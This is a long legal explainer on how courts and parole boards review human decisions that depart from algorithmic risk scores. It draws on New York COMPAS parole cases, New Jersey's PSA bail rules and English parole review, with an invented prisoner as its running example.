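# Reviewing Human Decisions That Depart from Algorithmic Recommendations

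## What a departure is and who reviews it

Judges, parole boards, benefits officials and doctors often decide with an algorithm's output in front of them. The output may be a score, such as an estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, or a recommendation, such as release with monthly check-ins. The law usually leaves the human free to decide against the output. Such a decision is a departure, and researchers who count departures call them overrides. An appeal court, a court of judicial review, an internal appeals unit, a supervisor or a jury may then have to judge the decision.

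The tool that produces the output can be anything from a points scale to a machine-learning model. Most tools in criminal justice are closer to a points scale. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found only one working risk tool built on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

Daniel Reed, an invented prisoner, is in the ninth year of a twelve-year sentence for a robbery in which he broke a shopkeeper's jaw. When he comes before a parole panel, his file includes a score of 2 out of 10 from a risk assessment tool, whose manual labels that score "low risk." Police rearrested 8 in 100 past prisoners with that score within three years of release. The panel interviews Reed for twenty minutes and refuses to release him. Its written decision cites the violence of the robbery and his vague plans for work but doesn't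 mention the score.

Nothing in the file specified what the panel should do, so it is less clear than most people would think that the panel went against the tool.

### From a score to a recommendation

A score estimates a fact, and somebody has to write a rule to turn it into a recommendation, which proposes an action.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that many American courts use before trial, uses nine facts about a defendant's age, charge and record to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, plus a flag for violence. According to APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, written by the initiative that supports courts in using the PSA, these scores alone are not an instruction to release or detain anyone. Local officials have to draw up a grid that assigns each pair of scores to a level of supervision, and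 a second table that attaches conditions to each level. In the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, a defendant who scores 3 for missing court can be assigned a level from 2 to 5, depending on the new-arrest score, and a violence flag adds one level.

Let *X* be the recorded facts about a person. The tool computes a score *s* = *f*(*X*). The table is a second function, *r*, which combines the score with other facts *c*, such as the current charge, to give a recommendation *R* = *r*(*s*, *c*). A decision *D* is a departure when *D* ≠ *R*. Statisticians can test *f* by comparing its forecasts with what people went on to do, but they cannot test *r* in the same way because it also includes a choice about how much risk to accept.

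The two functions can lead to opposite conclusions. Hassan Travis, whose case the New Jersey courts heard in 2017, scored 1 out of 6 on both PSA scales, the lowest possible score, yet the recommendation was against release. The New Jersey Supreme Court explained in *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018) that the state's table, the Decision Making Framework, produces that recommendation for certain charges regardless of the scores, and Travis was charged with first-degree robbery. A judge who released him would have departed from the recommendation while agreeing with the scores. The court also held that a recommendation based only on the charge cannot justify detention by itself, except for the few very grave charges where the statute presumes detention.

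Another jurisdiction could run the same PSA and get a different recommendation. APPR leaves detention out of its model table, reasoning that state and federal law determine who is eligible for it. It does suggest that officials may want to place people charged with serious violent offenses under more supervision than their scores imply. Under such a table, Travis's file would have contained advice about release conditions but not about jail.

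### How much force a recommendation has

Suppose Reed's score had come with a recommendation to release him. If the recommendation was advisory, the panel had at most to consider it before deciding as it thought best. If it was presumptive, the panel had to follow it unless it gave reasons for not doing so, and a statute may say how good those reasons have to be. If it was binding, the panel had no choice. For example, if the law required every prisoner with a score of 3 or less to be released on the first eligible date, the refusal would be unlawful whatever reasons the panel gave.

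Michigan's parole guidelines have strong presumptive force. Officials award points for such things as the offence, conduct in prison and age, and a total of +3 or more puts a prisoner in the "high probability of parole" band. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Corrections Code of 1953*, a statistical risk screening is only one of the inputs that the guidelines may use, so the band is hardly a forecast, despite its name. The band matters because the code lets the board refuse parole to a prisoner in it only for "substantial and compelling objective reasons stated in writing". For offences committed since 12 December 2018, those reasons must come from a closed list of eleven. The rules in New Jersey and New York are much less demanding. New Jersey's bail statute requires a judge to explain a refusal to follow the recommendation, and New York's parole regulations require reasons for departing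 from the scores of COMPAS, a commercial risk and needs assessment.

How far a recommendation binds an official depends on the legal setting and has little to do with how good the advice is. The High Court's *Secretary of State for Justice v The Parole Board* (2026) provides an example that doesn't involve an algorithm. In 2022 the English Parole Board recommended moving Reginald Zenshen, who was serving life for murder, to an open prison. The minister was free to refuse and did, but Zenshen won a judicial review of the refusal. In October 2025 the same Board directed Zenshen's release, and this time the minister had a duty to comply. The earlier refusal shows that rejecting advice can be unlawful even when the advice is not binding. Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, warns of the opposite mistake in the lecture *AI and Public Law*. Officials who have discretion and follow an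 algorithm unthinkingly may be "fettering" that discretion, which means unlawfully giving it up.

### When it is unclear whether anyone departed

Reed's panel had a score but no table linking scores to recommendations. To call the refusal a departure, a reviewer has to supply the missing rule, and the obvious one ("low risk means release") is a value judgement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a tool's raw output is a probability, that someone must divide it into "high" and "low", and that no data can settle whether the cutoff belongs at 20, 35 or 45 per cent. The refusal goes against Reed's score if the law tolerates a 10 per cent chance of rearrest, but fits the score if the law tolerates only 5 per cent. The manual's label "low risk" hides this judgement, because whoever wrote the manual has already chosen a cutoff, which may differ from the law's.

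The tool may also predict something other than what the law requires the board to decide. Reed's score concerns any rearrest within three years. The English Board, deciding on a life prisoner, must decide whether confinement is still necessary for the protection of the public. Michigan's board needs "reasonable assurance" that the prisoner will not become a menace to society, a statutory test that the Michigan Courts' *Appeals From and Objections to Parole Board Decisions* sets out for judges. The tool's statistics count an arrest for shoplifting as fully as any other, though it matters very little under either test, and they leave out a murder in the fifth year, which would be decisive under both. In a case close to the shoplifting example, Zenshen was caught trying to steal about £30 of goods from his employer shortly before his release. A rearrest tool is meant to predict that sort of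 event, but the Board gave great weight to a professional judgement that the attempted theft showed no increase in his risk of causing harm.

APPR acknowledges the same gap in the PSA, whose scores for people charged with sex offences or domestic violence predict only general or violent offending. Following a tool despite such a mismatch can be a legal problem, since Sales suggests that using an output for a decision it was not meant to support may amount to taking an irrelevant consideration into account, which is a ground for striking the decision down.

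The panel may have refused because it thought Reed's risk was higher than 8 in 100, perhaps based on something in the interview that the tool had no access to. Or it may have accepted the figure but thought nine years too short for a broken jaw. The panel disagrees with the tool only in the first case, but an outside observer can't tell the two refusals apart. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who report high rates of override among judges, make the same distinction in their framework between a judge's forecast and the judge's decision, which may also reflect deterrence or retribution. An override rate measures how often judges decided differently, so it can't by itself show how often they disagreed with the tool's prediction.

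Sometimes the recommendation is wrong by the tool's own rules. In the second of two cases against Jonathan Mercedes, the PSA counted an earlier shooting charge as "pending" at the time of a drug offence, which raised his scores. The trial judge examined the basis for the scores, said that the recommendation would have been for release without this factor, and released Mercedes. The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed with the judge on the definition of a pending charge. Whether the judge departed from the tool depends on whether his decision is compared with the recommendation it gave or the one it would have given with correct inputs.

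### The reviewers and their standards

American courts that review government agencies commonly ask whether a decision was "arbitrary and capricious". They check whether the agency considered what the statute told it to consider and whether its explanation connects the facts to the choice. A judge may have to uphold a choice that he or she thinks is poor. English judicial review is broadly similar. Sales describes courts that typically look for an unfair procedure, a decision outside the legal limits of the power, or irrationality (a decision outside the range of reasonable responses), rather than judging the merits.

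"Abuse of discretion" is the usual American phrase for review of a trial judge, and some states apply it to parole boards, but its meaning varies. In New Jersey, a judge abuses the discretion to detain by relying on an impermissible basis or irrelevant factors, failing to consider all the relevant factors, or making a clear error of judgement. The Michigan Supreme Court's *In re Parole of McBrayer* (2023) applies the standard only to the outcome of the board's decision, which must lie within "the range of reasonable and principled outcomes".

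Richard McBrayer, who had repeatedly raped his stepdaughter, scored +11 on the Michigan parole guidelines, far above the threshold. The board granted him parole four times between 2011 and 2020, and each time a lower court reversed it. The last time, the Court of Appeals reasoned that the board should have refused parole because there were substantial and compelling reasons to do so. The Supreme Court called this analysis incomplete. Such reasons allow the board to depart from the guidelines but don't require it to, and a court may overturn the decision only if following the guidelines was outside the reasonable range. The court found that following them was within that range because McBrayer had a clean prison record, had completed therapy and had been assessed as low risk. It accepted that people could reasonably disagree with the board, and treated that as a reason to let the decision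 stand.

In a fresh decision, the reviewer answers the original question again without deferring to the first answer. England introduced this kind of review on 31 December 2025. In murder and certain other life-sentence cases, the minister can have a release decision referred to the High Court, which decides for itself whether the prisoner still needs to be confined. There are also more limited forms of review. The Board will reconsider its own decisions for error of law, irrationality or unfairness, and it can set aside a release when new information comes to light. Judicial review remains available after that. A single release can therefore be examined by several reviewers, each considering a different question.

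Reed could not use the strongest of these routes. The English referral applies only to directions to release, and only a prosecutor or victim who objects to a grant can bring the appeal used in *McBrayer*. Both guard against releasing the wrong person. A panel that denies release despite a low risk score may therefore face less scrutiny than one that grants release despite a high score.

Courts review a departure for negligence only after someone has been harmed. If a doctor overrides a diagnostic tool and the patient suffers for it, the patient can sue for compensation. The judge or jury then asks whether the doctor took the care a competent doctor would have taken, and whether failing to do so caused the injury. The court does not send the decision back to be made again. Courts also see a skewed sample of departures, because patients do not sue over those that turned out well.

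### Reasoning and result

Without deciding the matter afresh, a court can find fault with how a panel reached its decision or with the decision itself. English judges call these grounds process rationality and outcome rationality. The leading recent account comes from a 2025 judgment by Mr Justice Chamberlain. Public Law for Everyone's *KP v Foreign Secretary* (2025), a legal commentary, welcomes the judgment as a restatement of the law, and in Zenshen's case the High Court relied on the judgment. A decision fails on process when the decision-maker leaves out something it had to consider, takes into account something it had to ignore, or reasons with a logical error or a serious gap. It fails on outcome when no reasonable decision-maker could have reached it, even if the reasoning has none of these faults.

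If Reed wins because the panel overlooked his score, another panel must decide the case and may still refuse after considering the score. If he wins because no reasonable panel could have refused, a court will not uphold a second refusal on the same facts. Courts find the first kind of fault more readily. Solicitors Journal's *R (Halliday) v Parole Board* reports that a court overturned a parole decision because the panel had relied on matters that were untrue or that it had itself discounted. The court still asked only whether the evidence could reasonably support the conclusion, not whether it compelled it.

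The boundary between a complaint about process and one about the result is open to argument. When the minister challenged the Board's refusal to set aside Zenshen's release, he argued, among other things, that the process was flawed because the Board had never found out why Zenshen stole. Zenshen's lawyers answered that this was an attack on the result. Solicitors Journal's *R (Secretary of State for Justice) v Parole Board* reports that the minister lost. Litigants have good reason to present a complaint about the result as one about process, because a missing step is easier to prove than an unreasonable conclusion.

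Reed's lawyer can use both kinds, and they raise three questions. The first is whether saying nothing about the score is an error in itself, even if a panel that had considered it would also have refused. The second is how far a panel may depart from what a score of 2 supports, and whether the violence of a robbery nine years ago is a good enough reason to depart that far. The third, and most ambitious, is whether it can be unreasonable for a panel to prefer its own forecast if the tool errs less often than parole panels do. English courts are cautious about overturning parole decisions largely because Board members are experts in assessing risk, and that reason is weaker if a points scale assesses it better. But the panel had to decide about Reed in particular, and the scale's record is an average over thousands of prisoners.

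## When ignoring a recommendation is a legal error

Daniel Reed's parole panel never mentioned his score of 2 out of 10. To show that this silence was unlawful in itself, his lawyer must establish that the law required the panel to consider the score and that the panel failed to do so.

The lawyer says the panel did not engage with the score. A panel engages with a score when it shows that it considered and responded to the score, whether or not it followed it.

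### Four ways to fail

The most obvious failure is never running the tool on the prisoner, so the panel decides from the interview and the rest of the file. In a less obvious failure, the score is in the file but the decision doesn't mention it, as in Reed's case. A reviewer who has only the decision can't tell whether the panel overlooked the score or read it and thought it unimportant.

A panel can also mention an assessment without discussing its scores. In the New York parole denial reproduced in *Matter of Belgrave v NYS Bd. of Parole* (2014), the panel wrote that "note is made" of the sentencing minutes, COMPAS, the parole packet, risks, needs and several other things. It then attacked the prisoner's account of the crime. The mention of COMPAS shows that the panel knew an assessment existed, but not what the scores were or whether the panel thought they helped the prisoner.

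The hardest failure to detect is a formulaic reason. The panel acknowledges the low score but refuses release for a reason that would fit any prisoner. In New York, panels often take that reason straight from the parole statute, stating that release would be "incompatible with the welfare of society". A reviewer can test the reason by asking whether it would fit equally well in another prisoner's file. If it would, the panel hasn't explained why it departed from this prisoner's score.

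A missing assessment is easy to prove, but a court must use judgement to decide whether the panel's stated reason is just a stock phrase. If the court is very strict about this, it comes close to deciding whether the reason was a good one.

### What a panel must consider and what it may

In law, a relevant consideration is a matter that properly bears on a decision, and it can be mandatory or permissive. A decision-maker must take a mandatory consideration into account, or the decision is unlawful. The decision-maker may choose whether to use a permissive consideration, and a court will interfere with that choice only if it is irrational.

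Risk tools in New York parole have gone from optional to required. Before October 2011, state law required the Parole Board to write guidelines that "may consider the use of" a risk and needs assessment. An amendment then required written procedures that "shall incorporate risk and needs principles". In *Montane v Evans* (2014), the Appellate Division, the state's intermediate appeal court, concluded that the Board's review of each prisoner must now include an instrument that measures rehabilitation and the likelihood of success on parole.

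A regulation can have the same effect. In Massachusetts, the Commissioner of Correction refused Martin McCauley medical parole without the standardised risk assessment that a state regulation required. The state's highest court called the refusal arbitrary and capricious in April 2023, as Ankney (2024) reports in *Massachusetts High Court Calls Denial of Prisoner's Medical Parole without Risk Assessment*. Because the regulation made the assessment compulsory, the court did not have to decide how useful it was.

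### When no statute mentions the tool

Reed's lawyer may have no such rule to rely on. The argument then has to start from the general law of judicial review:

1. A decision-maker must consider any available fact that is so obviously material to the legal question that no reasonable decision-maker would leave it out.
2. The legal question for a parole panel includes a forecast of what the prisoner will do after release.
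3. The tool's output is good evidence about that forecast.
4. The output is in the file, or the panel could obtain it at little cost.
5. Therefore the panel must consider the output.

The conclusion is modest, since it leaves the panel free to reject the output once it has considered it.

English courts accept the principle about obviously material facts but use it sparingly, because a judge who found many facts obviously material would in effect be writing the statute's list of factors. Most parole laws require a forecast. In New York, for example, the parole board must consider whether there is "a reasonable probability" that the prisoner will live at liberty without breaking the law. The argument would fail for a decision about how much punishment a robbery deserves, because that decision doesn't involve a forecast.

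Most of the difficulty lies in the claim that the output is good evidence. Evidence *E* bears on a hypothesis *H* when learning *E* changes the probability of *H*, that is, when P(*H* | *E*) ≠ P(*H*). Suppose police rearrest 30% of all released prisoners within three years, but only 8% of those with Reed's score. A panel that knew nothing else about Reed would have to cut its estimate of his chance of rearrest by almost three-quarters on learning his score, so the score is plainly material.

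But a tool's output can be poor evidence. In *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, Williams (2021) explains the usual measures of performance with an imaginary system that picks out pictures of suns from a set of 14 suns and 9 lightning bolts. The system labels 7 pictures as suns and is right about 4 of them. It also correctly rejects 6 bolts, so it classifies 10 of the 23 pictures correctly. A picture drawn at random from the set has a 14 in 23 chance of being a sun, or about 61 per cent. If the system has labelled the picture a sun, the chance falls to 4 in 7, or about 57 per cent. Nobody should call an official unreasonable for ignoring that system, so anyone who argues that a score is obviously material ought to produce figures for what it adds.

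Reed's score adds information even though the tool computed it from facts that the panel had already read. In the notation used earlier, *s* = *f*(*X*), and the panel has *X* but not *f*. It knows Reed's age and his earlier convictions, but it doesn't know how often people with that combination of facts were later rearrested. The score supplies this, so reading the file is no substitute for reading the score.

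The lawyer must also show that the output was available, which is easy here because Reed's score was in his file. It would be much harder to argue that a panel must buy a tool, check that it works on the local prison population and train its members to use it.

A court might still reject the argument because the legislature has already chosen the factors. New York's statute lists eight, including the prisoner's record in prison, release plans, the seriousness of the offence and any earlier convictions. Judges have reason to hesitate before adding to so detailed a list. Peters noted in *Montane* that even when the legislature introduced risk assessment, it stressed that it did not mean to interfere with the Board members' "independent judgment". This is a good answer to anyone who wants the score to outrank the listed factors, but a weaker one to Reed, who only wants the panel to consider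 the score. Requiring a panel to consider certain factors does not forbid it to consider others, and the same statute calls for a forecast.

The panel can also reply that it decides how much weight each factor gets. New York judges have repeatedly said that the Board need not give the factors equal weight or discuss each one. A duty to consider the score still matters when a panel may give it no weight, because giving it no weight is a decision the panel can make badly. A panel meets the duty if it discounts Reed's score because of something he said at the interview, but not if it never looked at the score. The written refusal may be the same in both cases, and a reviewer cannot tell which occurred unless the law also requires the panel to explain itself. Arguments about whether a panel considered a tool therefore tend to become arguments about its reasons.

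One reply is that the tool may be invalid for the particular person. Philip Hawthorne, a New York prisoner with a serious mental illness, scored 2 out of 10 on COMPAS for risk of arrest and 1 for absconding, but 7 for felony violence and 10 for prison misconduct. He committed nearly all his disciplinary offences in the four months after a prison doctor stopped his medication and he became psychotic. A trial judge found COMPAS inadequate for prisoners with mental illness and ordered the Board to prepare a version tailored to him. In *Matter of Hawthorne v Stanford* (2016), the Appellate Division, Third Department, struck out that order because the legislature had left the choice of instrument to the Board. The court did not decide whether COMPAS suited him, but it gave him a new hearing because the Board had relied on misconduct caused by the prison's own medical error.

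Hawthorne's misconduct score had the same defect as the Board's reasoning. A panel that noticed this would have had an excellent reason to discount the score, and should have stated it. The possibility that a tool is wrong about someone is a reason to address its score and doesn't excuse silence, because a panel that says nothing may not have noticed any problem.

Officials sometimes cannot tell whether their tool is valid. Williams discusses the 2020 *Bridges* case, in which South Wales Police used facial recognition software without knowing what data its supplier had trained it on. The Court of Appeal held that the force had not done all it reasonably could to check for bias, and that the supplier's commercial confidentiality did not relieve the force of its duty. A parole panel in the same position could fairly give a score little weight, and could also fairly say that the score is not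 "obviously" material.

The general argument works for Reed if someone has tested his tool on people like him, and it is weaker when the evidence for the tool is weaker. New York's courts have had little need for this argument because the state has a statute and, since 2017, an unusually specific regulation.

### New York's rule and the cases that led to it

New York prisoners challenge parole denials in the state's Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name. Appeals go to the Appellate Division, which has four regional departments, and then to the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court.

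The early cases were about panels that had never run the tool. In *Garfield v. Evans* (2013), decided by the New York Appellate Division, a man serving 12½ to 25 years for robbery had his hearing in October 2011, the month the amendment came into force. The Board had already trained its members to use COMPAS, but his panel did not use it. The Board accepted that the amendment required it to build risk and needs principles into its decisions, and that it had used COMPAS since February 2012. The judges found "no justification" for the omission and ordered a new hearing, without asking whether a COMPAS assessment would have been favourable or would have changed the result. Later that year, in *Matter of Warmuth v New York State Div. of Parole* (2013), the Board conceded a new hearing to another prisoner whose panel had failed to use an "available" COMPAS assessment.

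The statute did not name COMPAS in either case. The courts treated COMPAS as compulsory because the law required something like it and the Board already had it available. This reasoning is close to the general argument, with a statute to support the first step.

Once parole panels began using COMPAS, the Appellate Division required little more of them. Montane was serving 3 to 9 years for his part in a drug conspiracy when the Board refused him parole in 2012. A trial judge found that the Board had looked almost exclusively at the seriousness of the crime. Peters and the other appeal judges disagreed, because the record showed that the Board had also considered his clean disciplinary record, his release plans and his COMPAS assessment. They held that the Board was entitled to give the crime more weight than these other factors.

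Prisoners' lawyers thought this left the Board free to read the scores and then disregard them. Alfred O'Connor made that complaint to the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, at the September 2015 oral argument in *Matter of Linares v Evans* (2015). He argued that the Board's rules let members dismiss a COMPAS result "out of hand for no reason". He wanted the Board, at a minimum, to require members who override a result to explain why. He told the judges that the COMPAS manual provides for this, and that probation officers, who carry out 40,000 of these assessments a year, already work under such a rule.

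Kate Nepveu, arguing for the Board, answered that COMPAS was one consideration among others. She said that the legislature could have written a presumptive guideline if it had wanted one, and that the Board had been required since 1977 to give detailed reasons for every denial.

O'Connor replied that a reason for refusing parole does not explain why a panel rejected a score. A panel that writes "we have concluded that you will reoffend" has given its ground for the refusal, but it has not explained why it disbelieves an assessment that puts the risk of reoffending low. Judge Rivera then asked why the Board should have to explain departing from COMPAS when it may pass over the listed factors without explanation. O'Connor said that members use the listed factors to make their own subjective forecast, whereas COMPAS is a separate method of making the same forecast. This seems right. A panel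 can find a letter of support unpersuasive without contradicting anybody, but if it rates a prisoner's risk as high when the tool rates it as low, the two forecasts conflict, and the prisoner will naturally want to know why the panel trusts its own.

Judge Pigott had a more practical worry, that the Board would simply add a line to its denials announcing that it had considered COMPAS.

In 2017 the Board amended its regulation much as O'Connor had wanted. The current text, *Parole release decision-making* (9 NYCRR 8002.2(a)), requires the Board to be "guided by" risk and needs principles, including the scores from a periodically validated instrument. If a denial departs from those scores, the Board must "specify any scale" from which it departed and "provide an individualized reason for such departure".

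The word "scale" matters because a COMPAS report contains many separate scales, including ones for felony violence, arrest, absconding, criminal involvement, prison misconduct and drug use after release. A panel that fears a prisoner will abscond has to say that it rejects the absconding score and explain why. It can't just reject the report as a whole. The reason must also be specific to the prisoner, so stock wording isn't enough.

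The duty applies only to denials, so a panel that releases someone with high scores does not have to give this explanation. New York differs in this from England and Michigan, where the strongest forms of review are open only to those who object to a release. New Jersey's bail judges also have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but they work with a single recommendation rather than a page of scales. New York's regulation does not define "departs".

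The Supreme Court, New York County, applied the new rule in *Hill v New York State Bd. of Parole* (2020). George Hill had shot a police officer several times when he was 19. He had since spent more than 28 years in prison and earned three degrees. COMPAS rated him low on everything except his history of violence, which it rated medium. The Board called this "a mixed score" and found a reasonable probability that he would break the law again. It had mentioned the assessment, somewhat inaccurately, but the judge found no basis in its decision for that prediction and no individualised reason for departing from the scores.

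Yvette Green was serving 25 years to life for the murder of her young sister when a panel denied her parole. *Green v Towns* (2024), a decision of the Supreme Court, New York County, records that the panel acknowledged her low scores, "which this panel departs from, particularly felony violence, arrest and criminal involvement", but did not explain why. The Board's lawyers later suggested that the panel had been concerned about her judgement and compassion, and about her singling out one child for abuse. The judge was not persuaded, held that the Board had relied only on the seriousness of the crime, and set the denial aside.

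The judge also held that the panel had failed to "specify any scale". That is hard to follow, since felony violence, arrest and criminal involvement look very much like the names of scales. The panel's failure to give a reason was the stronger ground, and it would have been enough on its own. *Green* shows that a panel gains little by naming what it rejects without explaining why.

In *Matter of Cobaugh v New York State Bd. of Parole* (Supreme Court, New York County, 2025), the panel gave a reason, but for only one scale. Susan Cobaugh had paid a man $22,000 to kill a business associate whose life she had insured for $7.5 million. At her interview, a commissioner said she scored "low and unlikely" in every category. The panel denied parole, and its written decision departed from her absconding score because she had left New York after the murder, more than twenty years earlier. It hardly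 discussed the other scores. The judge vacated the denial in July 2025, partly because the panel had not considered whether two decades of rehabilitation affected the risk that she would abscond.

That criticism is open to question. Cobaugh's flight after the murder was a fact about her and was relevant to absconding, so the panel had given an individualised reason in the ordinary sense. The judge seems to have wanted a better reason, one that took account of her later conduct. The judge had stronger objections to the Board's failure to address the other scales and its habit of reciting the statute. The judge noted that reciting statutory language breaks the long-standing ban on "conclusory" reasons, quite apart from the rule about COMPAS.

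New York judges read the written decision together with the transcript of the interview, so the decision's failure to mention the score is not always conclusive. The transcript may show that the panel discussed the score, but it can also hurt the Board's case. Green's commissioner had told her "I'm glad to see that" about the same low scores from which the panel then departed. Reed's lawyer would want to read the full transcript of his twenty-minute interview before deciding what to argue.

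### Does a refusal because of the crime depart from a risk score?

Hill's panel predicted that he would reoffend, which plainly contradicted his scores. Many denials are based on the crime rather than a prediction of reoffending, and judges in the same New York county have disagreed about whether the regulation applies to those denials.

Dexter Robinson had the lowest possible COMPAS ratings for felony violence, rearrest, absconding and criminal involvement. The Board denied him release, finding that it would not be compatible with the welfare of society. Judge Rosa upheld the denial in January 2019, then changed her mind two months later when Robinson's side pointed out that she had overlooked the regulation. In *Robinson v Stanford* (Supreme Court, Dutchess County, 2019), she held that the Board's finding "directly contradicts" the scores. The Board therefore had to name the scales it was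 departing from and explain why, and its general statement that it had considered his risk to the community was not enough.

Kenneth Foy made the same argument five years later and lost. He had shot a woman who refused to speak to him, paralysing her from the neck down, and the next day had fired at the police who came to arrest him. The Board refused parole "despite your low risk and needs scores", because release would "trivialize the harm" to his victims and so be incompatible with the welfare of society. In *Matter of Foy v New York State Parole Bd* (Supreme Court, Dutchess County, 2024), Judge Acker held that this was not a departure, because the Board had not disagreed with any score. If it were always a departure to refuse parole to someone with low scores, the judge reasoned, the Board would have to give an individualised reason for every low score each time.

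The parole statute suggests a solution because it sets three conditions for release: there must be a reasonable probability that the prisoner will obey the law, release must be compatible with the welfare of society, and it must not "so deprecate the seriousness" of the crime as to undermine respect for the law. A risk score is evidence about whether the prisoner will obey the law. It has no bearing on whether release would make the crime seem less serious, as even O'Connor conceded in *Linares*. If Reed's panel accepted his score but thought nine years was too short, it would be odd to make the panel explain why it disagreed with the score.

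The condition about the welfare of society causes the trouble because it can mean either danger or respect for the victims. Robinson's panel connected it with his risk to the community, which COMPAS measures, while Foy's panel connected it with the harm he had already done, which COMPAS does not measure. A refusal based on this condition departs from a low score only if the condition refers to danger. On this reading both judges may have reached the right result, although Judge Rosa's reasoning was broad enough to have helped Foy as well. If a panel hasn't made clear which meaning it intended, the phrase is only a formula and a court should send the case back.

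In *Foy*, Judge Acker considered it important that the Board never said it was departing from a score. Three weeks later, the court in *Green* ruled against a panel that had said it was departing from one. Awkwardly, a cautious panel would conclude from this that it should praise the low scores, avoid the word "departs" and write about the crime.

New York courts have limited this tactic by holding that the Board may not refuse parole solely because the offence was serious. In principle, a panel has to explain the score if it relies on danger, and show that it weighed other factors if it relies on the crime. But Judge Acker read the rule as applying only where there is no aggravating circumstance, and counted Foy's repeated acts of violence and the lasting harm to his victim as aggravating. On that reading, most people serving life sentences for violence have done something that would make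 the rule inapplicable.

Appeal courts have ruled both ways when a prisoner has low risk scores but committed a terrible crime. *Montane* favours the Board, as does *Robles v. Fischer* (2014), in which the judges found that the Board had properly considered COMPAS and upheld a denial based on the welfare of society and the seriousness of the crimes. In *Matter of Coleman v New York State Dept. of Corr. & Community Supervision* (2018), the Appellate Division, Second Department, sided with the prisoner. David Coleman had killed a 14-year-old girl when he was 17. Nearly four decades later, he had three college degrees, a commendation for trying to save another prisoner's life, and a "low" rating on every COMPAS risk factor. The judges found no support in the record for any of the Board's conclusions, including its conclusion about the seriousness of the crime, and called the refusal irrational.

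None of these rulings interprets the word "departs", and all three concern hearings held before the 2017 amendment. The Appellate Division, Third Department came closer to interpreting it in a more recent case, *Matter of Copeland v Towns* (2025). Phillip Copeland had helped plan and carry out the killing of a police officer in 1988. The Board refused him parole in November 2022, then vacated that decision on an internal appeal because the panel had not explained its departure from his low scores. A new panel refused him again in September 2023. On 31 December 2025 the appeal judges upheld the second refusal, noting that the Board had considered his low score along with the seriousness of his crimes. They did not need to decide what counts as a departure, because Copeland did not dispute that he had received a proper new hearing and was mainly challenging the length of time before his next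 one. A trial judge who has to decide can still find support for either *Robinson* or *Foy*.

Reed's case would be hard to decide in New York. His panel cited the violence of the robbery, which looks like a judgement about the crime, and his vague plans for work, which matter largely because people without work may be more likely to reoffend. Judge Rosa would probably see an unexplained departure, while Judge Acker would probably notice that the panel never said it disagreed with the score.

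### What a successful challenge achieves

Prisoners who win these cases get a new hearing. In *Cobaugh* the judge expressly took no view of the outcome and accepted that the next panel might refuse parole again. The judge in *Green* wrote that keeping her in prison seemed to serve no useful purpose, but let the Board either grant parole or specify each scale and give its reasons. The appeal judges in Coleman's case found the decision to refuse him parole irrational on the whole record, but they too only sent the case back to the Board.

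When a denial lacks an explanation, having the same panel write one may not be enough. In Cobaugh's case, the Board offered to issue an amended decision with more detail. The judge refused because the defect went back to the interview; the first fifteen of the transcript's twenty-six pages were entirely about the crime. Even without that defect, a panel that has already refused parole, and knows that a court is waiting for its reasons, will look for reasons that support the refusal. In both *Cobaugh* and *Hill*, the court sent the prisoner to different commissioners.

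Many prisoners never need to go to court, because the Board hears appeals against its own decisions. Under *Determination of the Appeal* in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, an appeals unit makes a recommendation and three Board members decide. If the unit takes longer than four months, the prisoner may go to court without waiting for a decision.

Some of these internal appeals succeed on grounds involving COMPAS. In September 2021, the New York State Board of Parole vacated its November 2020 denial of Adolfo Rodriguez, whose only listed ground of appeal was "Board did not consider and/or departed from COMPAS" (*Administrative Appeal Decision*, 2021). The Board had vacated Derrick Vaughn's denial the year before, and his record lists the same single ground (New York State Board of Parole, 2020). These entries give the prisoner's argument, not the Board's reasoning, and the label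 doesn't distinguish ignoring a score from departing from one. Copeland's case is better evidence because the appeal court recorded why the Board had reversed the first denial. The Board was still vacating denials in August 2026, when it overturned its refusal of Gee Gibson, but that entry lists no ground (New York State Board of Parole, 2026).

Delay hurts prisoners who challenge a denial. The Board must see a refused prisoner again within 24 months, and courts generally treat a challenge to the old denial as moot once there is a new one. The Board argued mootness against Hill, who had appeared before it for a seventh time while his case was pending, but the judge made an exception because the new refusal repeated the faults of the earlier one. Cobaugh first won an appeal, within the Board, almost a year after the denial she was challenging. The Board refused her again within two months,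 and by the time the court vacated that refusal, she had spent some twenty-one months contesting denials without being released.

A court can do little about a second refusal if the new panel has followed the required steps. One trial court held the Board in contempt in 2015 for failing to give a prisoner the kind of hearing the court had ordered. According to Prison Legal News' *New York Parole Board Repeatedly Held in Contempt*, an appeal court reversed the finding a year later because a different panel had heard the case and had considered his COMPAS assessment.

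Copeland faced a longer wait for his next hearing after he won his appeal. When the Board first refused him parole, in November 2022, it set an 18-month wait. After the appeal, a new panel refused him and set a 24-month wait, counted from the same date. He argued that the Board was punishing him for appealing. The judges in *Copeland* called this speculation. They also held that the presumption of vindictiveness, which protects defendants who receive a longer sentence after a successful appeal, does not apply to parole because nobody has a constitutional right to parole. The Board refused him again at his next hearing, in November 2024.

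## The duty to give reasons for departing

Suppose Daniel Reed's parole panel had added one sentence to its refusal, explaining that it gave his score little weight because he plans to live with the man who helped him commit the robbery. A reviewer could then see that the panel disagreed with the forecast and wasn't simply adding punishment for an old crime. The reviewer could also check the transcript to see whether Reed said he planned to live with him. Reed's lawyer could challenge the reason, perhaps by showing that the other man is in prison.

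Having to write such a sentence can also change the decision. A panel member who disliked Reed at the interview, and has no better reason to refuse him, may find nothing acceptable to write and follow the recommendation instead. But members with good reasons to depart may also follow it, because writing takes time and puts their names to a disagreement that could turn out badly.

### New Jersey's rule

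The New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Notification to eligible defendant by court, conditions of release* (2021) requires a judge whose order is contrary to a risk assessment's recommendation to put an explanation "in the document that authorizes the eligible defendant's release". The wording covers a judge who releases someone against the recommendation or under stricter conditions than the tool proposed. It doesn't fit a judge who detains a defendant against a recommendation of release, since that judge signs no release document. New York's parole rule, by contrast, applies only to refusals. The difference is smaller in practice, because a New Jersey judge usually needs clear and convincing evidence to detain anyone.

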